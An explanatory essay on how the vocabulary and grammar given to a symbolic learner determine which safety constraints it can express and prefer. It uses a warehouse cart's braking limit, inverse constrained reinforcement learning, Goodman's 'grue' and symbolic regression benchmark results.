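# How the choice of predicates and grammar shapes the safety constraints an AI can learn

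## Safety constraints, predicates and grammars

A safety constraint is a condition that an agent (any system that acts, such as a robot or a trained control program) must never violate. Some constraints apply to a single state ("the cart touches nobody"), and others to an action in a state ("no acceleration within two metres of a person"). A constraint can also apply to a whole trajectory, which is the record of states and actions over a run ("the cart reaches a charger before its battery runs out").

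Engineers often write such conditions by hand, which gets hard when the right condition depends on the circumstances. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car merging onto a highway, where the safe gap to the next car depends on speed, traffic and weather. A program can instead learn the condition from examples or from recordings of experts at work. If the program returns a symbolic rule, a formula such as "speed is at most 2 m/s, or the nearest person is at least 4 m away", an engineer can read it and a solver can check it. But such a program builds its rules from parts that its designers chose beforehand, so it cannot learn a constraint that those parts cannot form, however much data it receives.

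### How a constraint differs from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number that the designers attach to each step. Designers can discourage collisions with a penalty, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objection that an agent may still choose a collision with a 100-point penalty if it expects more reward elsewhere. For example, a cart that would gain 150 points from a quick delivery still comes out 50 points ahead if it hits someone on the way. A constraint rules out the collision regardless of the reward.

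The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which keeps reward and cost as separate quantities. Each step, with state s and action a, earns a reward r(s, a) and incurs one or more costs cᵢ(s, a), and the agent's task is to

maximise E[Σ r(s, a)] subject to E[Σ cᵢ(s, a)] ≤ εᵢ for every i,

where E is the average over runs and εᵢ is the budget for cost i. Liu and colleagues call a constraint soft when its budget lies above the lowest cost that any trajectory can achieve, because the agent may then overspend on some runs if it underspends on others. Setting the budget to that minimum, usually zero, makes the constraint hard. The word "never" in the definition of a safety constraint asks for a hard one. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) puts collision avoidance for autonomous cars in this class, since it depends on the current state alone and is "neither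 cumulative nor probabilistic".

A well-chosen penalty cannot always replace a constraint. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best permitted point is x = arcsin ε, where sin x reaches its limit. The penalty version instead minimises cos x + c·sin x, for a fixed coefficient c, with no constraint on sin x. This sum is concave over the interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. For c below 1 the minimum is at x = π/2, which violates the constraint; for c above 1 it is at x = 0, which satisfies the constraint but makes cos x larger than necessary. No value of c gives arcsin ε. The failure depends on the shape of the problem. In convex problems a correct coefficient generally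 exists, though it may be hard to find, and Ramirez and colleagues do not object to using penalties for mere preferences.

A learner that infers a constraint can behave differently from one that infers a penalty when circumstances change. Liu and colleagues describe a network with a short route that earns 10 and passes through a certain state, and a longer route that earns 9 and avoids it. An expert always takes the longer route. The state may be off limits, or entering it may carry a penalty of a little more than 1, say 1.5. Either explanation leads a learner to copy the expert. Suppose the longer route then earns only 8. A learner that inferred a constraint still avoids the state, but one that inferred the penalty enters it, because 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, which is more than 8.

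### A cart that must be able to stop

For example, a delivery cart in a warehouse is moving at v metres per second straight towards the nearest person, who stands d metres ahead. The constraint is that the cart must always be able to stop before reaching the person.

If the brakes slow the cart at a constant rate b, its speed after t seconds is v − bt, which reaches zero at t = v/b. The average speed over that time is v/2, so the cart covers (v/2)·(v/b) = v²/(2b) metres before it halts. It can stop in time exactly when v²/(2b) ≤ d, or

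v² ≤ 2bd.

On a dry floor the cart brakes at 2 m/s², so it can stop within a distance d if its speed v satisfies v² ≤ 4d. On a wet floor it brakes at 1 m/s², and the condition becomes v² ≤ 2d. Halting exactly at distance d counts as stopping in time. Halving the braking rate doubles the stopping distance, which is realistic, since the Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, part of the official British guidance for road users, gives wet-weather stopping distances as at least double the dry ones. With a person 4 m ahead, the speed limit is 4 m/s on the dry floor and about 2.8 m/s on the wet floor. A cart doing 4 m/s on the wet floor would need 8 m to stop, so it would hit the person at about 2.8 m/s.

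The same formula turns up in verified control systems. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a train that must not pass a point e on the track. The safety condition is x ≤ e, where x is the train's position. The controller has to preserve a stronger condition, x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, where v is the train's speed and B is its braking rate. The cart's constraint is of this stronger kind. A train one metre short of e, moving at 4 m/s with brakes of 2 m/s², satisfies x ≤ e but needs 4 metres to stop, so it will pass e.

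The cart's constraint is also simpler than a real machine would need, because it assumes that the cart brakes at once and the person stands still. The train's controller makes one decision per control cycle, so before it accelerates it must allow for the distance the train will cover until the next decision. People also move. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, prove robots safe around moving obstacles whose top speed is known. They find that "safe" is harder to define in this setting, because an obstacle can run into a robot that has already stopped.

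### Predicates, vocabularies and grammars

A predicate is a basic true-or-false test on a state, such as "speed is at most 2 m/s". The vocabulary of a learner is its stock of variables, operators and predicates, and its grammar fixes how they may combine into larger expressions. The usual choice is a context-free grammar, which *Reinforcement Learning and Data-Generation for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2023) defines by four parts: non-terminals, which are placeholders; terminals, the symbols that appear in a finished expression; productions, which state what may replace each placeholder; and a start symbol. Here is a complete grammar for the cart, with Rule as the start symbol and vertical bars between alternatives:

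```
Rule  → Atom | (not Rule) | (Rule and Rule) | (Rule or Rule)
Atom  → Var ≤ Const | Const ≤ Var
Var   → v | d
Const → 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10
```

An expression starts as Rule, and its placeholders are replaced until none remain. Rule can become (Rule and Rule), and each inner Rule can become an Atom. The left Atom can become v ≤ 2 and the right one 1 ≤ d. The result is (v ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ d), which means that the cart moves at most 2 m/s and the person is at least 1 m away. Any finished expression built this way is a rule, a candidate constraint that permits exactly the states in which it is true.

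The set of all such rules is the hypothesis space. Two variables, two directions of comparison and eleven constants make 44 predicates, which give 1,936 rules of the form (Atom and Atom). Since a Rule can contain further Rules, there is no limit on a rule's length, and the space is infinite. It is still narrow, because none of its rules compares v with d or uses multiplication. Such restrictions are called language bias. In *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, Cropper and Dumančić (2020) say that an appropriate language bias is necessary for efficient learning and that choosing one is a major challenge.

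The grammar above uses the *threshold vocabulary*, with tests on one variable at a time. A *product vocabulary* also allows multiplication, which takes two changed lines:

```
Atom → Term ≤ Term
Term → Var | Const | (Term × Term)
```

A *wet-floor vocabulary* keeps the products and adds one predicate, wet, which is true when the floor is wet:

```
Atom → Term ≤ Term | wet
```

| Vocabulary | Dry limit, v² ≤ 4d | Wet limit, v² ≤ 2d | True constraint, covering both floors |
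|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | approximately | approximately | no |
| Product | exactly | exactly | no |
| Wet-floor | exactly | exactly | exactly |

With thresholds alone, every boundary between permitted and forbidden states is parallel to an axis, but v² = 4d is a curve. A rule can approximate the curve with steps. For example, ((v ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ d) or (v ≤ 4 and 4 ≤ d)) permits no dangerous state on a dry floor, but it forbids a cart from moving at 3 m/s with 3 m available, even though the cart needs only 2.25 m to stop. Finer constants and more steps reduce the error, but no finite number of steps removes it when speed and distance are continuous.

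The product vocabulary can express both the dry-floor limit, (v × v) ≤ (4 × d), and the wet-floor limit, (v × v) ≤ (2 × d), but not which one applies. When v = 4 and d = 4, the true constraint permits the state on a dry floor and forbids it on a wet one, but a rule built only from v and d must treat both cases the same way. More arithmetic would not help, because speed and distance don't determine whether the floor is wet. With this vocabulary, the cart will be either needlessly slow on dry floors or dangerous on wet ones, and nothing in a learned rule shows that a predicate is missing.

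With the predicate wet, the true constraint is

((wet and (v × v) ≤ (2 × d)) or ((not wet) and (v × v) ≤ (4 × d))).

A shorter rule, ((v × v) ≤ (2 × d) or ((not wet) and (v × v) ≤ (4 × d))), permits exactly the same states, because any speed within the wet limit is also within the dry limit. A learning problem is realizable when its hypothesis space contains at least one correct rule, and of these three vocabularies only the wet-floor one makes the cart's problem realizable. If the cart could measure its current braking rate b, a vocabulary that included b would also work, because the single comparison v² ≤ 2bd would cover every floor. Feng and colleagues do something similar for the train. They treat its true response to the brakes as unknown, estimate it from accelerations measured during the run, and let the controller permit more as the estimate becomes more precise.

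### Three fields that search for formulas

Symbolic regression searches for both the form of an equation and the numbers in it to fit data, whereas ordinary regression adjusts only the numbers in a fixed form, such as a straight line. Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst (2025), in *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles*, define it as a search over concise expressions made of operators, input features and constants. Many programs imitate evolution by altering and recombining a population of formulas and keeping those that fit best. According to *Vitrify Exact Learning* (2026), current programs of this kind report the best formula they found at each size, which leaves the user to trade accuracy against simplicity. Some methods try every formula up to a given size, but only those built from operators the user chose, as *Is Dark Energy Dynamical?* (2026)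 notes of one such method. A symbolic regression program could recover the formula 0.25 × v × v from speeds and stopping distances measured on a dry floor, if its operators can express a square.

Program synthesis constructs a program from a statement of what the program must do. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, describes a version in which the user supplies a specification (a logical formula), a grammar of allowed programs, and a background theory, such as integer arithmetic, that gives the symbols their meaning. The task is to find an expression in the grammar that makes the specification true for all inputs. One of the paper's examples asks for a function f with f(x, y) = f(y, x) and f(x, y) ≥ x. A grammar that allows only sums has no solution, because symmetry forces the form ax + ay + c, the inequality can hold for every y only if a is 0, and no constant c is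 at least as large as every x. If the grammar also allows if-then-else, "if x ≥ y then x else y" is a solution. The most common search method is a loop in which a learning algorithm proposes a candidate, a solver looks for an input on which the candidate fails, and the algorithm adds that counterexample to its examples and tries again.

Inductive logic programming learns logical rules from examples. Cropper and Dumančić describe its input as a set of positive examples, a set of negative examples and a set of background knowledge, which contains the facts and predicates available for building rules. In their introductory example, Alice is happy and Bob, Claire and Dave are not. The background knowledge records who builds lego for a living and who enjoys lego. Only Alice does both, so the learner returns the rule that anyone who is a lego builder and enjoys lego is happy. *Honey, I shrunk the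 hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) defines the best rule as the one with the fewest errors on the examples, with ties going to the rule with the fewest conditions. People have traditionally supplied the predicates. In *Inductive logic programming at 30*, Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021) call the choice of background knowledge crucial to performance and report that domain experts often design it by hand, at some expense.

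### What evidence the learner receives

Symbolic regression and inductive logic programming both learn from labelled examples, cases where someone has already supplied the answer. For the cart, these could be test runs that each record a speed, a distance and whether the cart stopped in time, so the labels would cover only the states that someone tested.

A specification covers every state. For example, it might require a rule to permit a state if and only if braking from that state stops the cart within d metres. Both halves of the condition are needed, because a rule that permits nothing would satisfy the "only if" half. With a specification and a model of the brakes, a solver can search the whole range of speeds and distances for a counterexample. But someone must already know the physics, including how water on the floor affects the braking rate.

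Often the learner has only demonstrations, without labels or a specification. These are recorded trajectories of an expert who is assumed to respect the constraint. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the subject of Liu and colleagues' survey, infers the constraint from them. Its algorithms usually assume that the expert's reward function is known and look for places where the expert passed up reward. The learner finds the best behaviour under the constraints inferred so far, compares it with the demonstrations, forbids what the expert conspicuously avoided, and repeats until its behaviour matches the demonstrations. If a driver could always have delivered sooner by passing people at 4 m/s and never did, the learner infers a constraint against it. However, no recording shows a violation, and several constraints can usually explain the same drives.

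## How a grammar excludes some rules and ranks the rest

Several rules usually fit the same test data. Suppose that the cart, on a dry floor with a person 4 m ahead, can stop in time from 3 m/s but not from 5 m/s. The rules v ≤ 3, v ≤ 4 and (v × v) ≤ (4 × d) all fit both results, so choosing between them requires some basis other than the data. In *Declarative Bias in Equation Discovery*, Todorovski and Džeroski (1997) call any such basis a bias, following the computer scientist Tom Mitchell.

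Language bias determines which rules the learner can return, and preference bias is the order in which it favours them, for example shortest first. Further data can correct a preference. A learner that starts with v ≤ 4 will drop that rule and go on to the next in its order once the cart, moving at 4 m/s, hits a test dummy 2 m ahead. But if the grammar has no multiplication, the learner cannot reach the product rule with any amount of crash data.

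### Ways to state a language bias

In inductive logic programming the most popular way to state a language bias is the mode declaration. As Cropper and Dumančić explain, each declaration names a predicate that may appear in a rule, caps the number of times it may appear, and gives the type of each argument. Their examples include

```
modeb(2, parent(+person, -person))
```

The word modeb means that the predicate may appear among a rule's conditions (modeh is for its conclusion), and the 2 is the cap, since a person has at most two parents. A plus sign marks an argument that must already have a value, a minus sign marks one that the predicate supplies, and a hash sign marks a place for a constant. A set of declarations for the cart could look like this:

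```
modeh(1, permitted(+state))
modeb(1, speed(+state, -speed))
modeb(1, distance(+state, -length))
modeb(1, at_most(+speed, #speed))
modeb(1, at_least(+length, #length))
```

These allow the rule

```
permitted(S) :- speed(S,V), at_most(V,2), distance(S,D), at_least(D,1).
```

which means that a state is permitted if the speed is at most 2 and the distance at least 1. They do not allow at_most(V,D), because the second place takes only a constant. So five lines of typing rule out every comparison of speed with distance before the learner has seen any data.

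A metarule fixes the shape of a rule and leaves its predicates open. The chain metarule is

```
P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B).
```

where P, Q and R stand for predicates that the learner must fill in. Given facts about parents and some examples of grandparents, it can put "grandparent" for P and "parent" for both Q and R: A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of some C who is a parent of B. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020) describes metarules as a much stronger bias than mode declarations, because they specify the exact form of every rule.

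A learner restricted to a fixed set of metarules can have every predicate it needs and still fail. Cropper and Dumančić give the example of a program that must return the last letter of a word. The natural solution is recursive, because the last letter of a word is also the last letter of what remains when the first letter is removed. If none of the metarules allows recursion, the learner cannot find a program that works for words of every length, even if it has all the necessary list operations.

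Programs that search for equations often use physical units as a language bias. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) describes a search that adds only quantities with the same units and takes sines or exponentials only of pure numbers. Fewer than 5% of the otherwise valid formulas at a nesting depth of three may pass. A system called COPER used units in this way in 1986, according to *Equation discovery*, the Jožef Stefan Institute's short history of the field. For the cart, a strict check would reject the correct dry-floor rule, (v × v) ≤ (4 × d), if 4 were a pure number, because the left side is in m²/s² and the right side would be in metres. The 4 stands for 4 m/s², which is twice the braking rate, so the grammar needs either constants with units or a variable for the braking rate.

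Todorovski and Džeroski observed in 1997 that few discovery systems, if any, let users state the bias themselves. Most had it built into their code. Schaffer's E*, for instance, searched a small set of predefined equation structures. Their own system, Lagramge, takes a grammar as input, in which the user can add functions from the field of study to the ordinary mathematical operators. It rediscovered the correct equations in three artificial domains, and on a real-world problem it found equations that made sense to specialists and predicted accurately. A written grammar is also useful for safety work because an engineer can read it and see which operators are missing, such as multiplication.

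### Six predicates or one

On a dry floor, the product vocabulary needs one predicate for the cart's limit, (v × v) ≤ (4 × d). The threshold vocabulary, with 2.25 added to its constants, can approximate that limit with six:

(1 ≤ d and v ≤ 2) or (2.25 ≤ d and v ≤ 3) or (4 ≤ d and v ≤ 4).

The numbers in the rule come from the cart's stopping distances, which are 1, 2.25 and 4 m at speeds of 2, 3 and 4 m/s. Each of the three alternatives therefore touches the true limit at one corner, and the rule permits no dangerous state, but it forbids many safe ones. At v = 1 and d = 0.5 the cart needs only 0.25 m to stop, yet every alternative requires the person to be at least 1 m away. For the same reason, a parked cart breaks the rule whenever somebody is closer than 1 m. On a graph of speed against distance, the safe states with a person up to 4 m away fill an area of 32/3, or about 10.7. The six-predicate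 rule covers 7.75 of that area, so it forbids about 27% of the safe states.

Each further step would require two more predicates. A learner that prefers short rules therefore tends to use fewer steps, which makes its rule cruder. In the product vocabulary the same preference does no harm, because the exact rule is also very short.

### Probabilities and description lengths

Counting predicates is a rough way to rank rules. A probabilistic grammar gives a finer one by attaching a probability to every production, so that the alternatives for each placeholder add up to 1. Here is the product grammar with probabilities in square brackets and, to keep the arithmetic easy, only eight constants:

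```
Rule  → Atom [1/2] | (Rule and Rule) [1/4]
        | (Rule or Rule) [1/8] | (not Rule) [1/8]
Atom  → Term ≤ Term [1]
Term  → Var [1/4] | Const [1/4] | (Term × Term) [1/2]
Var   → v [1/2] | d [1/2]
Const → 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 [1/8 each]
```

The probability of an expression is the product of the probabilities of all the productions that build it. For (v × v) ≤ (4 × d), Rule becomes an Atom (1/2) and both sides of the comparison become products (1/2 each). The four inner Terms become three variables and a constant (1/4 each), the variables become v, v and d (1/2 each), and the constant becomes 4 (1/8). Altogether that makes

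1/2 × (1/2)² × (1/4)⁴ × (1/2)³ × 1/8 = 1/131,072 = 2⁻¹⁷.

An expression with probability p has a description length of −log₂ p bits, here 17, so each extra bit halves the probability. This is the length of the expression's codeword in an ideal code, which gives shorter codewords to more probable expressions.

The cruder rule (1 ≤ d and v ≤ 2) uses the "and" production (1/4), two Atoms (1/2 each), four simple Terms (1/4 each), two variables (1/2 each) and two constants (1/8 each). Its probability is therefore 2⁻²⁰, or 20 bits. The exact rule takes 3 bits fewer, so it is eight times as probable under this grammar.

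Now make products rare. Let a Term become a product with probability 1/32, and a variable or a constant with probability 31/64 each. Both grammars can produce exactly the same expressions, but the order of the two rules is reversed:

| Rule | Products likely (1/2) | Products rare (1/32) |
|---|---|---|
| (v × v) ≤ (4 × d) | 1 in 131,072 (17 bits) | about 1 in 2.4 million (21.2 bits) |
| (1 ≤ d and v ≤ 2) | 1 in 1,048,576 (20 bits) | about 1 in 74,000 (16.2 bits) |

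The reversal matters only while the data fit both rules. If the cart is tested only at 2 m/s and 4 m/s, with a person 1 m ahead, both rules classify the tests correctly and the grammar determines which ranks higher. Another test at 1 m/s with a person 0.5 m ahead, in which the cart stops in time, eliminates the cruder rule under either grammar.

The six-predicate rule is much longer, at 66 bits when products are likely (with 2.25 in place of one of the eight constants). The grammar would rank it above the exact rule only if the probability of a product fell below about one in three million. At a probability of zero, the exact rule has no finite description length, and the preference becomes a language bias.

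A person who chooses these probabilities after seeing the results can make almost any favoured rule look simple. *SJEPA* (2026), which describes a system that learns symbolic models of how things change over time, therefore requires researchers to fix complexity weights before the final test or to tune them on separate validation data. It also recommends putting equivalent expressions into one standard form before scoring them, so that (4 × d) and (d × 4) don't count as different answers.

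Brence, Džeroski and Todorovski (2025) start from a probabilistic grammar and repeatedly use the data to refine its production probabilities, which moves the search towards more promising formulas. In their experiments, this substantially raised the probability of the true equations. They attribute the limit on this gain to the grammar being context-free, which means a production has the same probability wherever its placeholder occurs.

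In the cart example, the rule (v × d) ≤ (4 × v) uses the same productions as (v × v) ≤ (4 × d), so every setting of the probabilities ranks them equally. Yet for a moving cart the first rule reduces to d ≤ 4, which permits any speed as long as the person is close. A grammar that took context into account could distinguish the two rules. Todorovski's *Using Domain Knowledge on Population Dynamics Modeling for Equation Discovery* describes an extension of Lagramge that turns expert knowledge about animal populations into context-dependent grammars. The added knowledge made the search considerably more efficient and more robust to noise.

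### One operator for a whole calculator

One response to the risk of leaving something out is a grammar that can express everything. For the formulas on a scientific calculator, such a grammar needs only one operator. Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, showed that

eml(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y),

together with the constant 1, generates all of them: arithmetic, powers, logarithms, trigonometric functions, and constants such as π. The name stands for "exp minus log", and the whole grammar is S → 1 | eml(S, S), plus any input variables.

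The exponential is immediate, because eml(x, 1) = exp(x) − ln 1 = exp(x). The logarithm takes three applications:

ln z = eml(1, eml(eml(1, z), 1)).

The innermost one gives e − ln z. The next raises e to that power, which gives eᵉ/z. The outermost subtracts the logarithm of eᵉ/z from e. That logarithm is e − ln z, so the result is ln z.

In a follow-up, *Diversity of EML-type operators* (2026), Odrzywołek explains that "all elementary functions" means those one can key into a scientific calculator. Some mathematicians also count the roots of general polynomials as elementary, and the operator does not generate those. It also needs complex numbers in intermediate steps to produce π and the trigonometric functions.

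Expressions in this grammar can be very long. If each 1, variable and eml counts as one symbol, exp(x) takes 3 symbols and ln x takes 7. Odrzywołek's compiler, which translates ordinary formulas mechanically, produces 193 symbols for π. A shorter version may exist, since an exhaustive search has established only that π needs more than 53. The compiler gives 41 symbols for x × y, but the search found a version with 17, so v × v, which takes three symbols in the product vocabulary, can take 17 here. Length matters because the number of candidates grows rapidly with it. One can build about 18 trillion expressions of 53 symbols from 1 and eml alone, and about 4 × 10⁵⁴ of 193 symbols.

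Odrzywołek also tried to find formulas by training instead of checking candidates one by one. The method starts with a full tree of eml operations with adjustable weights on their inputs, fits the weights to data by gradient descent, and rounds them to 0 or 1 to leave an exact formula. From random starting weights, it recovered the right formula in every run with trees two levels deep, in about a quarter of runs at three or four levels, and in fewer than 1% at five. At six levels it failed in all 448 attempts. But when Odrzywołek started from the correct weights and added random noise, training returned to the right formula every time, even at five and six levels, which shows that the deeper trees could express the formula even though training from random weights rarely found it.

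Giving a method more options can even make it recover the right formula less often. Gupta and LaGrow (2026), in *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression*, compared three ways of feeding the variables into a three-level tree, all of which could represent every target formula. One design included every option of another, plus others. This wider design never recovered one target that the narrower design recovered in 99.6% of runs, but it always recovered another that the narrower design recovered in 17%. The two designs started from different kinds of random weights, which may explain part of the gap. No design recovered a formula whose two halves were equally deep in any of 3,776 runs. Methods with a more conventional set of functions can do far better on suitable targets. *MorphingNet* (2026) reports 96 recoveries in 104 cases whose functions were in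 its library.

*Evaluating the Exp-Minus-Log Sheffer Operator for Battery Characterization* (Ipek, 2026) still sees a use for the operator in fitting battery models, because a complete grammar cannot fail by lacking an operator. It can still fail if a variable is missing, as the cart's product vocabulary does when the floor may be wet.

### How much the choice of language can matter

Description length also has a version that does not start from a grammar of rules. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data x in a programming language U, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program in U that outputs x. The value depends on the language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages U and W, meaning languages that can express every computation, there is a constant c such that

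|K_U(x) − K_W(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The proof uses an interpreter for U written in W. Putting the interpreter in front of any U program gives a W program with the same output, so K_W(x) is at most K_U(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter, so it depends on the two languages but not on x.

When the record of data is long enough, c is negligible, and theorists can reasonably treat complexity as a property of the data. With little data, c can determine which rule the learner chooses. Suppose a learner scores each rule by the bits needed to write it down plus the bits needed to correct its wrong predictions. The right rule needs no corrections, while a rule that predicts no better than a coin toss needs about one bit of correction per test run. If the choice of language makes the useless rule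 200 bits shorter than the right one, the learner will still prefer it after 100 runs and will switch only after about 200. An interpreter can easily be longer than 200 bits, and a warehouse may have only a few dozen braking tests.

The theorem is even less reassuring for grammars like the cart's, which are not universal. The threshold grammar cannot express v² ≤ 4d exactly at any length, so no constant bounds the difference in formula length between it and the product grammar. Even between grammars that express the same functions, the difference can grow as formulas get longer if the grammars cannot define an operation once and reuse it. An interpreter adds its length only once, but the exp-minus-log grammar has to spell out every multiplication in full. Ipek counts 67 symbols for one update of one branch of a battery model, which in ordinary notation is an exponential and four arithmetic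 operations. The full six-branch model takes 508 symbols.

### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a similar dependence on language in inductive reasoning generally. He defined a thing as "grue" if someone observes it before some future date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds first observed after that date.

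Whether the "green" or the "grue" hypothesis is simpler depends on which predicates the language takes as basic. In a language that starts with "green" and "blue", "grue" looks more complicated because its definition mentions a date. Goodman reversed this by inventing a second word, "bleen". A thing is bleen if someone observes it before the date and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. For a speaker who starts with "grue" and "bleen", a thing is green if someone observes it before the date and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen, so the definition of "green" now mentions the date.

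The cart can run into the same problem. Suppose that all its tests take place before 1 January, and call a floor *wret* if it is wet and the date is earlier than that, or if it is dry and the date is later. Take the shorter of the correct rules for both floors and put wret in place of wet:

((v × v) ≤ (2 × d) or ((not wret) and (v × v) ≤ (4 × d))).

The new rule has the same length and agrees with every test. From 1 January it applies the dry-floor limit to wet floors, where the cart may be unable to stop in time. In a vocabulary that contains wret but not wet, a preference for short rules would favor this one, because the correct rule would have to mention the date and would therefore be longer.

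Philosophers have tried several ways to rule such predicates out. In the lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, Speaks (2006) considers banning predicates that refer to times and places, limiting how a predicate may be defined, and appealing to natural properties. A ban on dates would also exclude "green" if "green" were defined using "grue" and "bleen". The appeal to natural properties does better. On this view, a predicate supports predictions only if the things it applies to really resemble one another, as green things do, and "grue" fails because it groups green things with blue ones. But the view needs an independent way to tell which properties are natural.

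Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. We should extend "green" rather than "grue" to new cases because people have used "green" in successful predictions far more often. By that standard "wet" is well entrenched, since drivers have long relied on separate stopping distances for wet roads, and nobody has made a prediction with "wret". *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that entrenchment does not solve the riddle. According to the encyclopedia article *Goodman, Nelson Henry*, a general account of which predicates support predictions is hard to find because logical form does not determine this.

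This is a problem for a learner, which has only the form of its rules and the data to go on. An engineer can reject "wret" because water reduces the wheels' grip and the date does not. That reason comes from knowing how brakes work, and somebody has to build that knowledge into the vocabulary before learning starts.

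## What symbolic regression benchmarks show about the choice of operators

When a symbolic regression program returns a simple formula for new data, nobody knows whether it is the right one. Researchers therefore test these programs on benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers. Benchmark designers pick a formula, compute its value at sampled points, and give the program only the points.

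Symbolic regression benchmarks also give the program a vocabulary. *Symbolic Regression via Neural-Guided Genetic Programming Population Seeding* (2021) defines a benchmark problem as a true formula, a set of sampled points and "a set of allowable tokens", meaning the operators and variables that the program may use. *Deep Generative Symbolic Regression* (2024), for example, gives each of its physics problems a standard set of operators plus the variables in the true formula. So the designers have already picked out the relevant variables, and usually the relevant operators too.

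### Fit and recovery

Benchmarks score fit and recovery. Fit is how close a formula's predictions come to data that the program has not seen. A common measure is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a formula that does no better than always predicting the average. Recovery is whether the program found the true formula. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) counts a formula as recovered if it differs from the true one only by an added constant or a constant factor. No algorithm can decide in every case whether two formulas are equivalent, so *ERBench* also compares their values at 1,000 random points. Both checks gave the same recovery rates.

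A formula can fit well without being right. Kahlmeyer and colleagues note that one cannot distinguish x² from x² + log x using slightly noisy data at large values of x, although the logarithm may matter scientifically. In an example from *ViSymRe* (2024), the true formula was 1 + p/(1 − p/3), where p is the product of two inputs, and the program returned 1.244 × e^(0.787p) − 0.243, with an R² of 1.0000. For p between 0 and 1, the two formulas never differ by much more than 0.01. But at p = 2.9 the true value is 88 and the returned formula gives about 12, because the true formula goes to infinity as p approaches 3 and the exponential does not.

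### The Feynman problems and SRBench

That formula is one of the Feynman problems, the best-known test set in the field. They come from *AI Feynman* (2019), in which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark took 100 formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures and added some harder ones. Their program found all 100, while Eureqa, a commercial program, found 71. Their program needed physical units to narrow the search for some formulas, such as the energy of a moving particle, mc²/√(1 − v²/c²), which Eureqa did not find.

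In 2021 La Cava and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on the Feynman problems and others, and released the data and code as SRBench. Recovery has improved a good deal since then. *Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints* (2025) reports a method that exactly recovers 74% of 117 noise-free Feynman formulas, more than any earlier method in its comparison. Given physical units and some extra ready-made variables, the method recovers nearly 92%.

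A ready-made variable can make up for a missing operator. Suppose the cart's threshold vocabulary had no multiplication but included the variable r = v²/d. The single test r ≤ 4 would then express the dry-floor limit exactly for any distance above zero.

*MOSAIC-SR* (2026) tests its method on 30 of the easier Feynman formulas, in a version with more realistic constants and ranges. After 300 search steps, the method fits 98.9% of the formulas and recovers 85.6%. The final 200 steps raise recovery to 87.8% without improving the fit score.

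Once the SRBench formulas were public, developers could tune their programs to them, which made comparisons less fair. Competitions in 2022 and 2023 added new formulas. Kahlmeyer and colleagues publish 10,000 formulas for development and keep the test formulas secret. They say the 2025 version of SRBench ranks methods mainly by prediction accuracy, which does not show whether a method finds the true formula.

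### Formulas that a program cannot express

A recovery rate also depends on which problems the researchers leave out. Morales and Sheppard (2025), in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression*, describe a program called SeTGAP. A neural network guesses how the output depends on each variable separately, and the program then merges the guesses into one formula. Before they tested it on the Feynman problems, Morales and Sheppard removed every formula that the network could not represent:

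- The network had learned from expressions with at most seven operators. At most two of those could be unary, which means that they apply to a single quantity, as a sine or a square root does, and unary operators could be nested only one level deep.
- The training expressions contained no power of 2/3, no fifth power and no arcsine, so formulas that needed one of these also went.

The filter left 78 formulas. SeTGAP recovered 61.2% of them on average, the second-best rate in the comparison. Kahlmeyer and colleagues count 119 formulas in the full Feynman set. If SeTGAP failed on every formula the filter removed, its rate over the full set would be about 40%.

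Morales and Sheppard disclose the filter, which is a fair way to compare how well programs search, but it also removes the cases where the vocabulary would have failed. *MorphingNet* reports a recovery rate that similarly leaves out 34 cases whose functions were not in the library. An engineer learning an unknown safety constraint cannot apply such a filter, because nobody knows in advance which operators the constraint needs.

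### What happens when an operator is missing

*Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (Yao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of operators directly by keeping the data and fitting procedure the same and changing only the terms a program could use to build its formulas. The program starts with the plain variables and, in each of up to five rounds, adds the term that reduces the error most.

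The full library contained powers, sines, cosines, exponentials, logarithms, square roots and some products of variables. With it, the program fit 77.7% of 129 problems well, meaning that its predictions were within 1% of the true value on more than 95% of the test points. Its formula had the right structure on 19.8% of the problems. When Yao and colleagues allowed only polynomial terms, these figures fell to 27.5% and 1.6%.

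Most engineers would notice that a library cut this drastically was thin. In a second experiment, closer to an honest oversight, Yao and colleagues picked 15 problems that each needed exactly one of four families of terms (exponentials, trigonometric functions, logarithms or fractional powers) and removed only that family. Good fits fell from 63% to 53%, a drop that could be due to chance with so few problems. Strict recovery, which requires an almost perfect match both inside and outside the range of the training data, fell from 20% to under 2%. Removing the same number of irrelevant terms barely changed either figure.

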